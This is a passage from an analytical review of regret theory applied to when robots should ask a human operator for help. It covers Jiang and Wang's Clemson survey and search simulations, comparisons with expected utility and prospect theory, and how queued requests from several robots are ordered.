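| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.155 | 0.264 | 0.074 |

When the ratio of request cost to error cost is 0.52, the weighting has the larger effect, and a robot with both components asks more often than expected value recommends. With these parameters, the robot starts asking less often than expected value recommends once the ratio exceeds about 0.53, which is a request cost of 16 when an error costs 30.

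The effect of weighting depends on whether the differences are squared. At 0.6, weighting alone raises the threshold slightly, from 0.400 to 0.417. With squared differences, the same weighting lowers the threshold from 0.308 to 0.276, because squaring has already brought it below 0.37, where weighting has the opposite effect.

The disputed band also varies from person to person. Jiang and Wang use a two-parameter version of Prelec's formula, in which the parameter β1 shifts the crossing point. With the exponent still at 0.65, lowering β1 from 1 to 0.8 moves the crossing from 0.37 to 0.59, and raising it to 1.2 moves the crossing to 0.19. When β1 is 0.8, weighting discourages requests once they cost more than 41% as much as an error, while a convex Q still encourages them.

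### A curved utility makes the same requests

All these patterns of asking, including the ones with weighting, could come from an agent that feels no regret.

Take an expected-utility agent and let B(h) be how bad it is to lose h, on a scale where losing nothing is 0 and losing L is 1. This agent asks when 1 − p is greater than B(h), so its threshold is 1 − B(h). Now choose

B(h) = Q(h) / (Q(h) + Q(L − h)).

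As h goes from 0 to L, B(h) rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it is a valid measure of how bad a loss is. The agent's threshold then equals the unweighted regret threshold, so as long as L stays fixed, the two agents make the same requests at every confidence and every request cost. The argument also works with weighting if we set B(h) to 1 minus the combined threshold, because B(h) still rises from 0 to 1.

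With squared differences, a loss of 15 is half as bad as a loss of 30 under this utility, and a loss of 3 is 1/82 as bad. Badness grows at an increasing rate up to a loss of 15, then at a decreasing rate. This scale is odd, but expected utility theory allows it.

So even a complete record of when someone asks for help can't show that regret is the cause if every error costs the same. In the 2019 simulation, every error costs 30. The survey behind it has nearly the same limitation, because Jiang and Wang kept the loss from a dropped item at either 0.9 or 1.0 of each participant's maximum to stop the range of costs from influencing people's answers. They used the survey to find eight points of indifference, each with a different cost for the human option. If a regret rule with increasing Q and w generated those points, some expected-utility agent could reproduce all eight. The fitted model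 might still predict a person's choices well, but that wouldn't show that the person was trying to avoid regret.

Varying the error cost would help distinguish squared regret from expected utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between losing 15 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 30, and also between losing 7.5 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 15. Under expected utility, losing 7.5 is then a quarter as bad as losing 30, so this person should be indifferent between losing 7.5 for certain and a 25% chance of losing 30. Squared regret also predicts the first two indifferences, but it predicts that the third occurs at a 10% chance of losing 30.

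Somasundaram and Diecidue found that people's regret aversion did not match their attitudes to risk, which is another reason not to infer regret from caution.

### Prospect theory's version of the pattern

Jiang and Wang cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory as evidence that most people show both habits. Prospect theory explains these habits without appealing to regret. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. This encourages gambling, since a loss of 30 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 15. People also give small chances too much weight (probability weighting), which discourages gambling when the chance of loss is small.

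Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, developed the weighting side of this explanation. They argued that an event has more impact when it makes an impossible outcome possible, or a possible outcome certain, than when it only makes a possible outcome more or less likely. Eliminating a 5% chance of an error should therefore be worth more to people than reducing the chance from 40% to 35%, and an infallible operator always eliminates the chance of an error.

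Regret theory and prospect theory can give similar cutoffs for asking for help. The table below shows the highest request cost at which a robot would ask under each theory when the error cost is 30. The prospect theory column assumes that the pain of a loss grows as the loss to the power 0.88, an estimate Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, and applies Prelec's weighting, with an exponent of 0.65, to the chance of error. The regret column uses squared differences and no weighting.

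| Chance of error | Average loss from acting | Regret | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 12 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 90% | 27 | 22.5 | 23.1 |

A robot following either regret theory or prospect theory would ask for help too readily when the risk of error is small and not readily enough when it is large. The theories disagree in the middle row because prospect theory, with these values, switches from caution to gambling when the penalty for a request is about a quarter of the penalty for an error, whereas unweighted regret switches at half. An experiment could best distinguish them by using request penalties between those points. Even then, different parameters would move prospect theory's switch, and a curved utility can imitate prospect theory while the error penalty stays fixed.

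People may be influenced by both. The experiments in *The coexistence of loss aversion and regret aversion in decision making* used pairs of two-outcome gambles designed to bring out both regret and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Both prospect theory and regret theory helped explain the choices. But loss aversion can't affect the search robot's choice if the reference point is zero cost. No outcome is then a gain, so the extra weight on losses multiplies both sides of the comparison equally and cancels out.

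### An operator who makes mistakes

Regret theory differs in kind from these other theories when the operator can be wrong. A request then no longer has the same outcome in every state, and regret depends on which of the robot's readings coincide with the operator's errors.

Suppose the robot is wrong 10% of the time and the operator 5% of the time. The team loses 30 when an answer is wrong, whoever decides, and 4 when the robot asks. The expected loss is 3 if the robot acts and 5.5 if it asks (4 plus 5% of 30). The expected value of asking, relative to acting, is therefore −2.5, so the expected-value rule has the robot act.

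In one version of the case, the operator errs only on readings that the robot also gets wrong. In the other, the two make their errors independently. The third column squares each difference and keeps its sign:

| State | Advantage of asking | Q | Chance if errors overlap | Chance if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | −4 | −16 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Only the robot wrong | +26 | +676 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
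| Both wrong | −4 | −16 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Only the operator wrong | −34 | −1,156 | 0 | 0.045 |

Multiplying the advantages by the chances gives −2.5 in both versions. Multiplying the Q values by the chances gives +18.6 if the errors overlap and −1.56 if they are independent. Under the regret rule, the robot therefore asks for help when the errors overlap but not when they are independent.

Over 100 readings, the overlapping operator corrects five of the robot's ten errors and adds none. The independent operator corrects 9.5 and adds 4.5, so the team is left with five errors either way. But when the independent operator replaces a correct reading with a wrong one, the team loses 34, from the request and the error combined. Squaring gives that loss more weight than the gain of 26 from a corrected error.

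Expected utility theory ranks asking and acting the same way in both versions, however curved the utility function is. In both, asking leads to a loss of 4 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 34 with probability 0.05, while acting leads to no loss with probability 0.9 and a loss of 30 with probability 0.1. Prospect theory, applied to each option separately, also ranks them the same way in both versions. A person who knew all the probabilities and asked in only one version would be showing something much closer to regret than a person who simply asks a lot.

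The reversal happens only in a fairly narrow range of request costs. The regret rule asks at any cost up to about 3.9 when the errors are independent, and up to about 5.6 when they overlap. The expected-value rule stops asking at 1.5 in both versions, so regret still makes the robot more cautious overall. At a request cost of 4, the regret rule stops asking only when more than about 83% of the operator's errors fall on readings that the robot got right. That is close to independence, which puts the share at 90%.

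Jiang and Wang avoid the problem by assuming that the operator is never wrong. But the operator in their task looks through the robot's own camera, so dust on the lens or a shadow over the object may mislead both the person and the sensor, making their errors overlap more. Mistakes from tiredness or haste are more likely to be unrelated to the sensor's. A designer using the regret rule with a real operator would therefore need to know how often both are wrong about the same cell, as well as how often each is wrong. A log of answered requests is a poor source for this, because the robot asks mostly about readings it doubts, so the log contains few of the confident, correct readings that a tired operator might overturn.

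## Measuring a person's regret, and how well the theory predicts people

A robot needs values for Q and w to follow the regret rule, and in the Clemson studies those values come from the person the robot works for. Jiang (2017), in *Modeling Human Decision-Making Under Risk Based on Regret-Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, reasons that robots act as an extension of their supervisor, so they should use that supervisor's own criterion when deciding whether to ask for a second look. That rules out averaging Q and w over many people. The warehouse survey that Jiang and Wang published in 2018 measures one person's Q and w in about an hour and a half.

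### How eight answers become a curve

Each survey question poses the warehouse choice between a robot that may drop an item, at a cost of L, and a worker who never does, at a cost of h. Here p is the probability that the robot's pick succeeds. The two costs stay fixed while p changes from one question to the next, until the participant likes both options equally. At that point the two sides of the regret rule balance:

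Q(L − h) = Q(h) × w(p) / (1 − w(p))

Anyone who knows w and Q(h) can now calculate Q(L − h). Q has no natural unit, so its first value is arbitrary. The survey's eight pairs of costs form a chain, in which each answer gives a point on Q that the next one starts from. The table shows the chain for an imaginary participant who squares differences and does not distort probabilities. Costs are fractions of the participant's range, and Q(0.5) is set to 1.

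| Error cost | Request cost | Indifferent at p (expected value) | Indifferent at p (squared differences) | New point on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.390 | Q(0.4) = 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.692 | Q(0.6) = 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.200 | Q(0.3) = 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.845 | Q(0.7) = 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.222 | 0.075 | Q(0.2) = 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.941 | Q(0.8) = 2.56 |
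| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.015 | Q(0.1) = 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.988 | Q(0.9) = 3.24 |

The weighting function w is also unknown. Jiang and Wang try different candidates for w, work out the Q that each implies, and keep the pair that best fits the participant's answers. The choice of w can change Q a lot. In the sixth row, an answer of 0.941 implies that Q(0.8) is 16 times Q(0.2) if the participant takes probabilities at face value, but only 5.7 times under Prelec's weighting with an exponent of 0.65. The ratio would be 4 for someone with no special aversion to large regrets.

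Because each point builds on the one before, a mistake early in the chain affects every later point. Mistakes also distort the curve more at high probabilities, where a small change in p makes a large change in the odds. Suppose the imaginary participant gets every row right except the last, settling on 0.97 instead of 0.988. Q(0.9) then drops from 3.24 to 1.29, which is less than Q(0.6). The search robot depends on this end of the curve. With a range of 30, the differences it compares are 0.05 and 0.95, both just outside the points the survey measures.

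### The screen and the anchoring problem

People who start from a given figure tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A participant who first sees a robot that nearly always succeeds may therefore settle on a different p from one who first sees a robot that nearly always fails. To offset this, the survey approaches each indifference point from both sides. It starts at a p where the participant prefers the robot and moves towards indifference, then does the same from a p where they prefer the worker. The formula uses the average of the two stopping points, so someone who stops at 0.75 on the way down and 0.65 on the way up gets 0.70.

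Averaging cancels the bias if the participant under-adjusts by the same amount in both directions. Equal under-adjustment is plausible in the middle of the scale but unlikely near the ends, since an indifference point of 0.988 leaves almost no room to start above it. The procedure also allows only ten questions for each pair of costs, covering both directions. If the participant still isn't indifferent after the tenth, it uses the last p as the indifference point.

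Participants rate, on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, how well each of three statements fits their feelings: that they prefer the robot, that they like both equally, and that they prefer the human. A person may half agree that the options are equal and still lean towards the robot, so Jiang and Wang handle these ratings with fuzzy set theory, in which something can partly belong to a category.

The screen also shows the expected value of each option, because participants in pilot tests had tried to work it out in their heads. Before the survey, the experimenter explained what expected value means, and the survey question was which option is better "economically". All this may well pull answers towards the expected-value rule. A warehouse worker who doesn't see the expected values might show more regret, or might only be more confused.

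Another part of the screen can have the opposite effect, leading people to choose as regret theory predicts. It lists the differences between the two options' outcomes, which is the comparison that the theory says people make. Jiang and Wang knew that showing outcomes side by side can have this effect, so they put the list in the right-hand margin, where people look less.

### Twelve students and ten test questions

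Fourteen graduate students in mechanical engineering at Clemson took part, including three women. Jiang and Wang dropped two as outliers and analysed the other twelve. Each student first named an amount of money whose loss would cause them significant regret, which set the range of costs. They then answered 80 questions for fitting the model and ten more for testing it. They answered the ten test questions twice, halfway through and at the end, so that Jiang and Wang could compare how well the model predicted the students' answers with how consistent those answers were.

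| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions, both rounds | 76.7% | 11.4 |
| Students' agreement with their own earlier answers | 71.7% | 20.4 |
| Model's predictions where the student answered the same way twice | 91.9% | 9.2 |

An agreement of 72% is normal for this kind of task. When Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo repeated 13 questions in a similar experiment, *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (2015), participants gave the same answer 73% to 80% of the time. Jiang and Wang conclude that their model predicts a student's answers as accurately as the student's own second attempt does.

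That is a lower standard than it sounds. Suppose a student picks the option they prefer 83% of the time and picks the other by mistake the rest of the time. Two answers to the same question would then agree only 72% of the time, because either one could be a mistake. A model that always named the preferred option would be right 83% of the time. Compared with that, 76.7% is decent but leaves room for improvement. The 91.9% is high partly because it excludes the questions to which students gave different answers, which are mostly the hard ones. One student gave the same answer twice on only three of the ten questions, and the model's perfect score for that student is based on those three.

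Ten questions are too few to measure the model's accuracy for one person precisely. If the model gets eight out of ten right, its true accuracy for that person could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The group result is more precise but still uncertain. Jiang and Wang report no significant difference between the model's accuracy and the students' self-agreement, and their test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference from 3.5 points in the students' favour to 13.5 points in the model's.

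The larger gap is that Jiang and Wang compare the model's predictions only with the students' answers. They don't report how often a plain expected-value rule or a fitted utility curve would have predicted the same answers. The students saw the expected values on the screen, so an expected-value rule might have done quite well. The experiment shows that the survey can produce a usable model of how an engineering student answers such questions, but not that regret is what makes the model usable. The students also had nothing to lose, since each received a flat $10. Jiang and Wang leave open whether such a model would improve a human-robot team's work.

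### Early support, and the trouble with columns

Economists tested regret theory on people long before anyone used it in robots. It appealed to them early on partly because it could explain preference reversals. People often choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. This is inconsistent if each gamble has a fixed value to them.

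Under squared differences it makes sense. Take an 80% chance of winning 4 and a 30% chance of winning 9, where every draw that wins the 9 also wins the 4:

| Choice | Weighted sum of squared differences | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Likely 4 against unlikely 9 | 0.5 × 16 − 0.3 × 25 = +0.5 | likely 4 |
| Unlikely 9 against a certain 3 | 0.3 × 36 − 0.7 × 9 = +4.5 | unlikely 9 |
| Certain 3 against likely 4 | 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.0 | certain 3 |

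This person chooses the likely 4 over the unlikely 9, but would accept 2.67 for the likely 4 and wants 3.56 for the unlikely 9. The three choices also form a cycle, which expected utility rules out. A competing explanation is that people may weigh prizes and probabilities differently when they set a price than when they choose. Because of this possibility, Jiang and Wang asked their participants only for choices.

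Another prediction concerns juxtaposition, meaning which outcomes fall in the same state. Researchers test it by rearranging the columns in which the prizes appear while keeping each gamble's prizes and chances the same. Suppose gamble A has a 40% chance of paying 10 and gamble B has a 25% chance of paying 15.

| Arrangement | Columns | Weighted sum for A against B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
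| Wins overlap | 25%: 10 against 15; 15%: 10 against 0; 60%: nothing | +8.75 | A |
| Wins are separate | 40%: 10 against 0; 25%: 0 against 15; 35%: nothing | −16.25 | B |

A shift towards A when the wins overlap could come from regret or from the display, because the overlap also spreads A's prize across two columns instead of one. Chris Starmer and the theory's co-founder Robert Sugden reported in 1993 that people give a chance more weight when a display splits it in two. This event-splitting effect would push people towards A even if they never compared the gambles, so this kind of test can't distinguish it from regret. In *Salience or event-splitting?*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) raise the same doubt about recent experiments on salience theory, a newer account in which the most striking contrasts between outcomes draw people's attention.

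### Looking for cycles one person at a time

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo designed a fairer test, with the same number of columns in every option. They also dealt with another weakness of earlier tests, which had given everyone the same gambles even though a cycle might appear only at amounts suited to a particular person. Bleichrodt and Cillo had helped produce the 2010 measurements of Q that supported regret theory.

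The 54 students in this experiment first answered questions that gave each of them a personal ladder of money amounts, spaced so that every step up was worth the same to that student. More questions then measured their Q. Finally, the experiment used each student's own ladder to build 14 sets of three options that should produce a cycle in anyone with a convex Q. In one set, with three equally likely states, the options paid these steps on the ladder:

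| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

As in the earlier three-state example, A beats B by two steps in one state and loses by one step in each of the others. The same is true of B against C and of C against A, so a person with a convex Q prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Of the 50 students left after exclusions, 35 had a convex Q, as regret theory requires. Averaged over the 14 sets, about 4% of students showed the predicted cycle and 6% showed the reverse one, which a convex Q rules out. Answering at random would have produced cycles 25% of the time. Baillon and colleagues also simulated people who followed regret theory but made mistakes. These simulated people always cycled more than 25% of the time, and about half the time under realistic assumptions, so error alone doesn't explain why the students cycled so rarely.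 Earlier experiments had found cycles in about 20% of cases, mostly in the predicted direction, so the evidence is mixed. Among the students whose Q was clearly curved, the few cycles tended to follow the direction of the curve, but none of these students cycled more than three times.

The same answers that give a convex Q under regret theory give a weighting function shaped much like Prelec's under prospect theory. Baillon and colleagues fitted both theories and found that prospect theory predicted the later choices better, though it too failed on some sets. A fitted Q could still predict an operator's requests, because the search robot's single choice between asking and acting can't produce a cycle. But the findings make it doubtful that the curve measures regret, and a robot that copies it may be copying the way its operator treats probabilities.

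### Larger samples

The early measurements came from small groups of students. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023), in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*, used the 2010 method with about 1,000 people online. They removed many who misunderstood the questions or just clicked through them, which left 312 for the analysis of regret.

The median answers gave a convex Q, as in the earlier work, but many individuals' answers did not. By one measure of curvature, 181 people had a convex Q and 131 a concave one. By another, which compares the steepness of different stretches of the curve, 51 had a convex Q, 84 had a concave one, and 177 had neither. Andersson and colleagues also included a question for which regret theory predicts a definite answer. Depending on the measure, between 21.5% and 44% of the 312 people both had a convex Q and answered this question as the theory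 predicts.

Some of the variation is surely noise, and losing more than two-thirds of the sample is a weakness. But the result matters for a robot meant to imitate one particular operator. The hyperbolic-sine curve in the 2019 search paper can only be convex, so it would wrongly model an operator with a concave curve as especially averse to large regrets. Age, income, education and the other characteristics in the survey didn't predict people's regret, so an operator's background doesn't help in guessing theirs.

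Paying participants according to their choices seems to matter less. Andersson and colleagues paid one group this way and gave another group hypothetical choices, and the two groups' regret attitudes did not differ significantly. This makes the flat $10 payment at Clemson less worrying.

Newer work tests the comparison between options without measuring Q first. It offers people two lotteries with the same prizes at the same chances, differing only in which prizes fall in the same state. Loewenfeld and Zheng, in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), found that overall, choices were the opposite of what regret theory predicts, and that a minority of people produced this pattern.

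People seem to compare options in some way. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict which gamble most people would choose. A network restricted to expected utility was right on 81.4% of pairs, and one restricted to a simple form of prospect theory on 82.3%. A network that could let each gamble affect the value of the other reached 84.8%, and most of the gain came from taking the other gamble's outcomes into account. However, existing theories that allow for such comparisons did no better than prospect theory. The models differ by only a few percentage points, which is too little to detect with twelve students answering ten test questions.

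### Whether people find out

Experiments can vary how much people learn about the option they chose and the one they turned down. With no feedback, people learn neither result. Partial feedback reveals the result of the option they chose, and complete feedback reveals both.

*The coexistence of loss aversion and regret aversion in decision making* (2026) compared all three. Without feedback, participants' choices fitted prospect theory. Signs of regret appeared only with feedback, and even then loss aversion had the larger effect. In an eye-tracking experiment by Bault, Wydoodt and Coricelli (2016), participants' eye movements before choosing were consistent with anticipating regret, but also showed them assessing each lottery's expected value.

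Other results fit the theory less well. Somasundaram and Diecidue found regret aversion even without feedback, and immediate feedback changed people's attitudes in a way the theory hadn't predicted. World Wide's *Regret Avoidance*, a seminar abstract, describes seven experiments with 538 people in which feedback made them take more risks, even when the risky option was worse on average. The change appeared right after the instructions, before anyone had received feedback, so expecting feedback was enough to cause it. An operator who behaved like this would let the robot act on its own more often once they knew they would see the results.

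The Clemson tasks differ in whether asking for help reveals how the robot would have done alone. In the warehouse task, if the robot tries to pick up an item, everyone sees whether it drops it, but if the worker does the job, nobody learns whether the robot would have managed. In the search task, the truth usually comes out only after the robot asks for help.

To see how much this could matter, suppose a person feels regret only about outcomes they find out about, and gets no extra pleasure from having chosen well. Take the earlier example, in which 21 of 22 "absent" readings were right and the costs were 30 and 1.5. Let the regret over a difference d be d² − d, which reproduces the squared rule when the person always learns the truth.

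| When the person learns the truth | Cost plus regret of asking | Cost plus regret of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 48.75 | 813.75 | ask |
| Only after asking (search) | 48.75 | 30 | act |
| Only after acting (warehouse) | 33 | 813.75 | ask |

In the search task, regret can now only count against asking, so this person asks less often than the expected-value rule recommends. In the warehouse, regret can only count against acting, so the same person asks more often than the rule recommends. This difference depends on leaving out the pleasure of a good choice. If relief at catching an error counts as much as regret at making one, the person asks in all three cases. Nobody has measured which version fits real operators, so the only safe course is to measure their regret under the feedback they will get on the job. For the search simulations, Jiang and Wang instead gave their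 robots a regret function from the warehouse survey.

Operators also decide repeatedly. Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024) studied regret lotteries, which encourage people to do something by letting those who don't do it find out that they would have won a prize. These worked better than other incentives when people decided once but worse when they decided repeatedly, and small changes in how the lottery worked had large effects. A search operator might face hundreds of cells in a shift. The survey, with 100 choices in a row, comes closer to that than most experiments, but in the procedure Jiang and Wang describe, no robot attempts a pick and students never find out whether the robot would have dropped the item.

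## Ordering the requests when several robots ask at once

An operator can look through only one robot's camera at a time, so when several of the ten search robots ask for help at once, software at the operator's station queues their requests. In the milder of Jiang and Wang's two conditions, the first place in the queue carries a penalty of 1.5, and each later place adds another 1.5. The station can also refuse a request, in which case the robot relies on its own reading.

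Refusals make sense even under expected value, because a robot that asks counts only its own costs. Suppose one robot has a "present" reading from a cell with a prior of 0.1, and acting on it would cost 23.8 on average. A second robot has an "absent" reading from a cell with a prior of 0.2, and acting on it would cost 2.9 on average. If it were alone, the second robot should ask, because 2.9 is more than the 1.5 that help would cost. With both robots in line, serving them costs 4.5 in total, whichever goes first. Refusing the second robot saves 3 in service costs and adds an average error cost of 2.9, so the station should refuse it.

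### How far back a robot should wait

For each robot, Jiang and Wang work out the net advantage of every place in the line over the robot's own reading. A place that costs h has a net advantage of

e(p, h) = (1 − w(p))Q(L − h) − w(p)Q(h).

This is the sum from the regret rule, calculated once for each place. The option of a robot acting on its own reading scores zero. Every place is compared with that option, so the comparisons can't form a cycle.

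The paper's theorem is that the net advantage e falls as the cost of the place, h, rises. A higher h makes a needless request worse, so Q(h) goes up. It also reduces what the team saves when the operator catches an error, so Q(L − h) goes down. Both changes lower e. The proof takes the derivative and needs only an increasing Q, so the theorem covers expected value too.

It follows that each robot has a last acceptable place. If acting is better than waiting fourth in line, it is also better than waiting fifth. The station should never leave a gap in the line either, since moving a robot forward always helps. At the milder condition's costs, the last acceptable places are:

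| Reading | Expected value | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| "Absent", prior 0.2 | 1st | 4th |
| "Absent", prior 0.1 | none | 3rd |
| "Present", prior 0.1 | 15th | 13th |

The regret rule keeps the two doubtful "absent" readings in line longer. In the last row, it drops the request sooner, because the penalty for a place that far back is more than half the penalty for an error.

Queueing theorists call a refusal to join a queue balking. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, trace balking to a model by Naor in which every customer gets the same reward for being served and the same penalty for waiting. All customers therefore stop joining at the same queue length. Raeissi and Farinelli object that the model omits the penalty for balking, since a robot that tries to manage alone may fail. For the search robot that penalty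 is (1 − p)L, so the last place in the queue it should accept depends on its confidence.

The robots in this study are simulated boats that monitor water. Each boat learns by trial and error when to join the queue for the operator and when to carry on alone. A boat that fails alone takes up more of the operator's time afterwards. The learned policies cut the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with a first-come, first-served queue that every boat had to join. The boats make these choices themselves, whereas in the Clemson method the station decides for the whole team.

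### Three robots in line

The station looks for the line with the largest total net advantage, counting a refused robot as zero. Jiang and Wang put the number of possible lines at roughly N!, the number of ways to order N robots. Ten robots can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and there are nearly 9.9 million possible lines if the station may refuse any of them.

Under expected value, most of these orderings tie. The net advantage of a place is (1 − p)L − h, so moving a robot from a place where h is 3 to one where h is 4.5 lowers its net advantage by 1.5, whatever its confidence p. If two robots swap places, one gains exactly what the other loses, so the total stays the same.

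The table shows the net advantage of the first three places, at costs of 1.5, 3 and 4.5, for three robots with different confidences. The calculation uses no probability weighting.

| Confidence | Rule | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Expected value | 22.5 | 21 | 19.5 |
| 0.5 | Expected value | 13.5 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | Expected value | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | Squared differences | 649.4 | 581.4 | 516.2 |
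| 0.5 | Squared differences | 405 | 360 | 315 |
| 0.8 | Squared differences | 160.7 | 138.6 | 113.9 |

Under expected value, all six orders total 36. Under squared differences, serving the least confident robot first gives a total of 1,123, and serving the most confident first gives 1,037. Moving from first place to second reduces the least confident robot's contribution to the total by 68 and the most confident robot's by only 22.

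The order matters only if Q is curved. With a linear Q, the net advantage is (1 − w(p))L − h, so every robot loses the same 1.5 by moving back a place, even with probability weighting. Weighting can still change which robots the station serves.

### Which robots are most urgent

Moving a robot from a place that costs h to a later one that costs h′ lowers its net advantage by

w(p)[Q(h′) − Q(h)] + (1 − w(p))[Q(L − h) − Q(L − h′)].

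The first bracket is the extra regret if the request turns out needless. The second is the relief lost if the operator catches an error. Both brackets span a cost difference of h′ − h, but at different points on the curve.

When both places have a cost below half of L, the second bracket is larger because it lies further out, where a convex Q is steeper. That bracket gets more weight when a robot is probably wrong, so the least confident robots lose the most by waiting and their requests are the most urgent.

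When the penalties for both places exceed half of L, the first bracket is larger, and the robots most likely to be right lose more by waiting. Suppose the operator is so busy that the first three places carry penalties of 16, 18 and 20, and the robots' confidences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Each robot would still do better to wait than to act, even in third place. The best order now serves the most confident robot first, for a total of 300.4 under squared differences, compared with 295.6 when the least confident goes first.

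(The exact turning point for any two places is where their costs add up to L. A concave Q, which Andersson and colleagues found in many people, would reverse both results.)

With these penalties, a needless request is the larger of the two regrets, so the operator goes first to the robot that needs help least, which is a strange order.

The best order does not depend on whose regret the robots copy in either of the 2019 conditions. In the milder one, no place in line costs more than half an error, so any convex Q puts the least confident robot first, with or without weighting. A station using expected value could adopt the same order, since every order has the same expected value. Regret affects only the length of the line, and the simulated lines were longer with it. In the harsher condition, the first two places cost 10 and 20, which add up to the error cost of 30, so swapping the two robots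 changes nothing. The third place costs as much as an error, so no robot should accept it.

Whether the order matters also depends on the choice of reference. If the station compared second place with first directly, the difference would be h′ − h whether the reading was right or wrong. The regret would then be Q(h′ − h) for every robot, and the order wouldn't matter even with a curved Q. Confidence affects urgency only because Jiang and Wang measure each place against the robot's own reading, which they call the "bottom line" of its options. That reference is sensible for deciding whether to serve a robot at all, but it is harder to justify when the station will serve both robots anyway, because neither will act on its own reading.

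### The 2019 algorithm

Checking millions of possible queues takes too long in a live search, so Jiang and Wang use a shortcut. The station first sets the length of the queue. It tries place 1, then place 2 and so on, each time counting the robots that would do better waiting in that place than acting. It stops when the place number reaches or exceeds the count. Robots that would do better acting than waiting in the last place go back to their own readings.

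The station then fills the line from the back. For each place, it picks the robot that would lose least by moving one place further back. Since no place is behind the last one, the station compares being in last place with relying on the robot's own reading. It repeats this with the remaining robots until only one is left, which goes first.

When every place costs less than half as much as an error, the backward step puts the robots it receives in the best order, because the most confident robot left in the pool always loses least. When places cost more than that, the order may not be the best. In the example with places at 16, 18 and 20, the robot with a confidence of 0.15 has the smallest advantage over acting, so the algorithm puts it last, though it should be first. The resulting order is 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, with a total of 296.4, about 1% below the best.

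The step that sets the length of the line has a more serious fault. Suppose five robots all have "absent" readings from cells with a prior of 0.1 and follow squared regret. Each would accept any of the first three places, so the best line has three robots. At place 3, the number of robots that would accept is still five, so the printed loop goes on to place 4, where the number drops to zero and the loop stops. The algorithm then refuses all five robots because none would accept place 4. A simulation that followed these steps exactly would sometimes leave the operator idle while robots with good reasons to ask acted on their own.

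The station also revises the line as the search goes on. In the simulation, the operator can answer three requests per time step, and new requests don't have to join at the back. In one published snapshot, the line shrinks from seven robots to four, and then new arrivals go in ahead of a robot that was already waiting. The formula counts only a robot's current place, not the time it has already waited, so the station could keep moving a fairly confident robot back. The place costs also don't quite fit this arrangement, because the third place has three times the cost of the first even though the operator answers both requests in the same step.

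### From millions of orders to a sort

In 2022, *Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search* removed the need to search through possible orders by proving that sorting the robots gives the best one. The result has two parts, one for ordering a fixed number of robots and one for choosing how many to include. Sorting ten robots takes a few dozen comparisons at most.

The 2019 formula is enough to show why sorting works. Collecting the terms in w(p) gives

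e(p, h) = Q(L − h) − w(p)S(h), where S(h) = Q(h) + Q(L − h).

For a fixed number of places, the Q(L − h) terms add up to the same total in any order, so the station only has to minimize the sum of w(p) × S(h). It does this by matching the largest weights with the smallest values of S. Take two robots with weights w₁ < w₂ and two places with S₁ > S₂. Giving the first robot the first place, rather than the second, changes the sum by (w₁ − w₂)(S₁ − S₂), which is negative. Swapping any pair that is in the wrong order therefore lowers the sum, and only a sorted line has no such pair. *SWAP* (2026), a paper on matching problems, uses the same argument for a wider class of cost tables, those that meet the Monge condition.

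The weight w(p) rises with confidence p, so sorting by weight is the same as sorting by confidence. With a convex Q, S is smallest when a place in the line costs half as much as an error, so the most confident robot should get the place whose cost is nearest to that. If three places cost 9, 15 and 18, and 15 is nearest to half the cost of an error, the most confident robot should get the middle place.

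The formula also determines which robots to serve. S is always positive, so a less confident robot gains more from any given place in the line than a more confident one. A line of M robots should therefore consist of the M least confident. With ten robots, the station can sort the line for each length from one to ten and keep the one with the highest total, or refuse everyone if no total is positive.

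If no place in the queue carries a penalty greater than half that of an error, a simple procedure is enough. The station lists the robots from least to most confident, assigns places in that order, and stops at the first robot that would do better to act without help. This procedure serves three of the five identical robots that the 2019 algorithm, as printed, turns away.

### When some robots can't afford to wait

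All of this assumes that every robot would lose the same amount by waiting in a given place in line. A robot that is holding up others or running low on battery loses more by waiting, and then even the average loss depends on the order in which the robots get help.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that share one human. Each agent needs a piece of information, which it can look for in existing records or get from the human. Each task has a delay weight, which is the loss from waiting one more period. If no search can succeed and the agents have no other work to do, the human should answer the question with the highest weight first, an old scheduling result called Smith's rule. Suppose the human is available half the time and two tasks have weights of 4 and 1. The task that goes second waits two extra periods on average, so the loss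 is 2 if the less urgent task goes second and 8 if the more urgent one does. Under expected value, such a difference in loss is a better reason to move a robot forward than the robot's confidence.

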